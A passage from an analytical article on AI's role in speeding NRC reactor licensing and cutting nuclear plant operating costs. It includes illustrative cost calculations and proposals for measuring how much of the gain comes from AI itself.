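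Aalo has reportedly used AI to cut its permitting workload by 92%. It also had a small reactor, DOE authorisation and a presidential deadline, so its schedule can't show how much time the AI saved. A company that wants to sell electricity from a similar reactor will normally still need an NRC licence, though under the October rule it can reuse the test data.

### Doubts about the pace

In May 2026, senators at a budget hearing questioned how the NRC was guarding against the risks of faster licensing, especially its plan to rely on data from DOE and the Defense Department. FedScoop's *NRC Efficiency Plan to Reuse DOE, DoD Data Met With Skepticism* reports that some of the agency's leaders also had doubts, at a time when attrition was high and workloads were growing. The NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff in two years.

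The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the faster reviews when the agency issued the Long Mott permit, saying it had shown that it could do "rigorous safety reviews on predictable timelines". The letter to TVA similarly stated that the NRC could use fewer resources and keep the same quality and thoroughness.

Meeting a deadline shows that a review was predictable, which matters to investors, but not that it was thorough. Better evidence of thoroughness would be how many safety problems are found after a permit is issued, and how many of those the staff could have found earlier. It is too soon to know this for Kemmerer, Clinch River or Long Mott.

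At the end of 2025, the NRC was preparing for ten new applications. Reviewing them at 25,000 hours each would occupy about 147 people for a year, if each person works 1,700 hours, compared with about 97 people at 16,500 hours each. More efficient reviews therefore help an agency that has lost staff, but only if it has kept the right specialists. Having enough people overall won't help if, for example, only two of them can assess a molten salt pump and five applications need them at once.

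### Halving operating costs

DOE's other main goal is to halve operating costs. The average US plant spent $31.76 to generate a megawatt-hour of electricity in 2023, according to NEI's *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025), a report from the industry's trade association. This covers operations, fuel and continuing capital spending, such as replacing worn equipment, but not the cost of building the plant.

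The calculation below uses NEI's total but assumes a split between the items to show what halving it would involve.

| Cost per megawatt-hour | Assumed today | With half the staff cost | One way to halve the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $13.00 | $6.50 | $5.20 (60% less) |
| Other operations | $7.00 | $7.00 | $3.50 (50% less) |
| Fuel | $6.00 | $6.00 | $4.20 (30% less) |
| Capital spending | $5.76 | $5.76 | $2.98 (48% less) |
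| Total | $31.76 | $25.26 | $15.88 |

Halving staff costs would lower the total cost by about 20%. Even a plant with no staff would cost $18.76 per megawatt-hour, more than half of today's figure. If "operating costs" means only staff and other operations, the target is a cut from $20 to $10, and halving staff costs would achieve about two-thirds of that cut.

AI would have to reduce the other costs in different ways. Better arrangements of fuel in the core could make the fuel last longer, but the plant would still pay market prices for uranium and enrichment. Better predictions of wear could let a plant keep a sound pump for longer, but a worn-out steam generator would still need replacing.

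Costs at US nuclear plants fell by nearly 40% between 2012 and 2023, but by only 0.9% in 2023, so the easiest savings may be gone. Halving costs from their 2023 level would take about 15 years at the average rate since 2012, but more than 75 years at the 2023 rate.

Small reactors could gain more from automation because they spread their staff costs over less electricity. If staff cost $26 per megawatt-hour and the other costs stayed the same, halving the staff cost would lower the total cost by only 29%.

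Operating costs are also only part of the price of nuclear electricity. World Nuclear Association's *Economics of Nuclear Power* explains that plants are expensive to build but relatively cheap to run. Suppose electricity from a new plant costs $120 per megawatt-hour over the plant's lifetime, including $32 for running the plant. Halving the running cost would lower the price by 13%.

### Measuring AI's own effect

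Comparing a review's actual length with its planned length can't isolate AI's effect, because a review can finish early without AI if the estimate was too generous. Comparing a 2026 review with one from 2020 has the same problem, because the rules, deadlines and reactor designs have changed. There are too few new reactors to compare whole projects statistically.

Individual tasks are easier to compare than whole projects. A reactor developer could take 40 similar sections of an application and randomly assign 20 to writers with AI and 20 to writers without. It would record the total hours worked on each section and the days until it was ready to sign. It would also count the errors that reviewers later found, because a faster draft that leads to more questions from the NRC may not save any time.

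The NRC could introduce a tool in some review teams before others. Suppose the typical time to settle a question falls from 60 days to 40 in teams with the tool, and from 60 to 48 in similar teams without it. Other reforms would probably account for 12 of the 20 days saved, and AI for the remaining eight. The agency would need to record these times before the rollout and count the questions that staff postpone to the operating licence, since postponing a question can look like settling it quickly.

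To measure savings in operating costs, a plant should record staff, fuel and capital spending separately for at least one full refuelling cycle before it adopts AI and at least one after, and compare the changes with those at similar plants that haven't adopted it. Costs per megawatt-hour rise when a plant shuts down to refuel, so comparing single years could show a saving that came only from the timing of the shutdown.

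Idaho National Laboratory has promised to record baselines for Prometheus, which would supply some of the data for this calculation. Project planners would also need to keep the full schedule, including the links between tasks. They could then replace the AI-assisted task times with the slower, non-AI ones and see how far the opening date moves.
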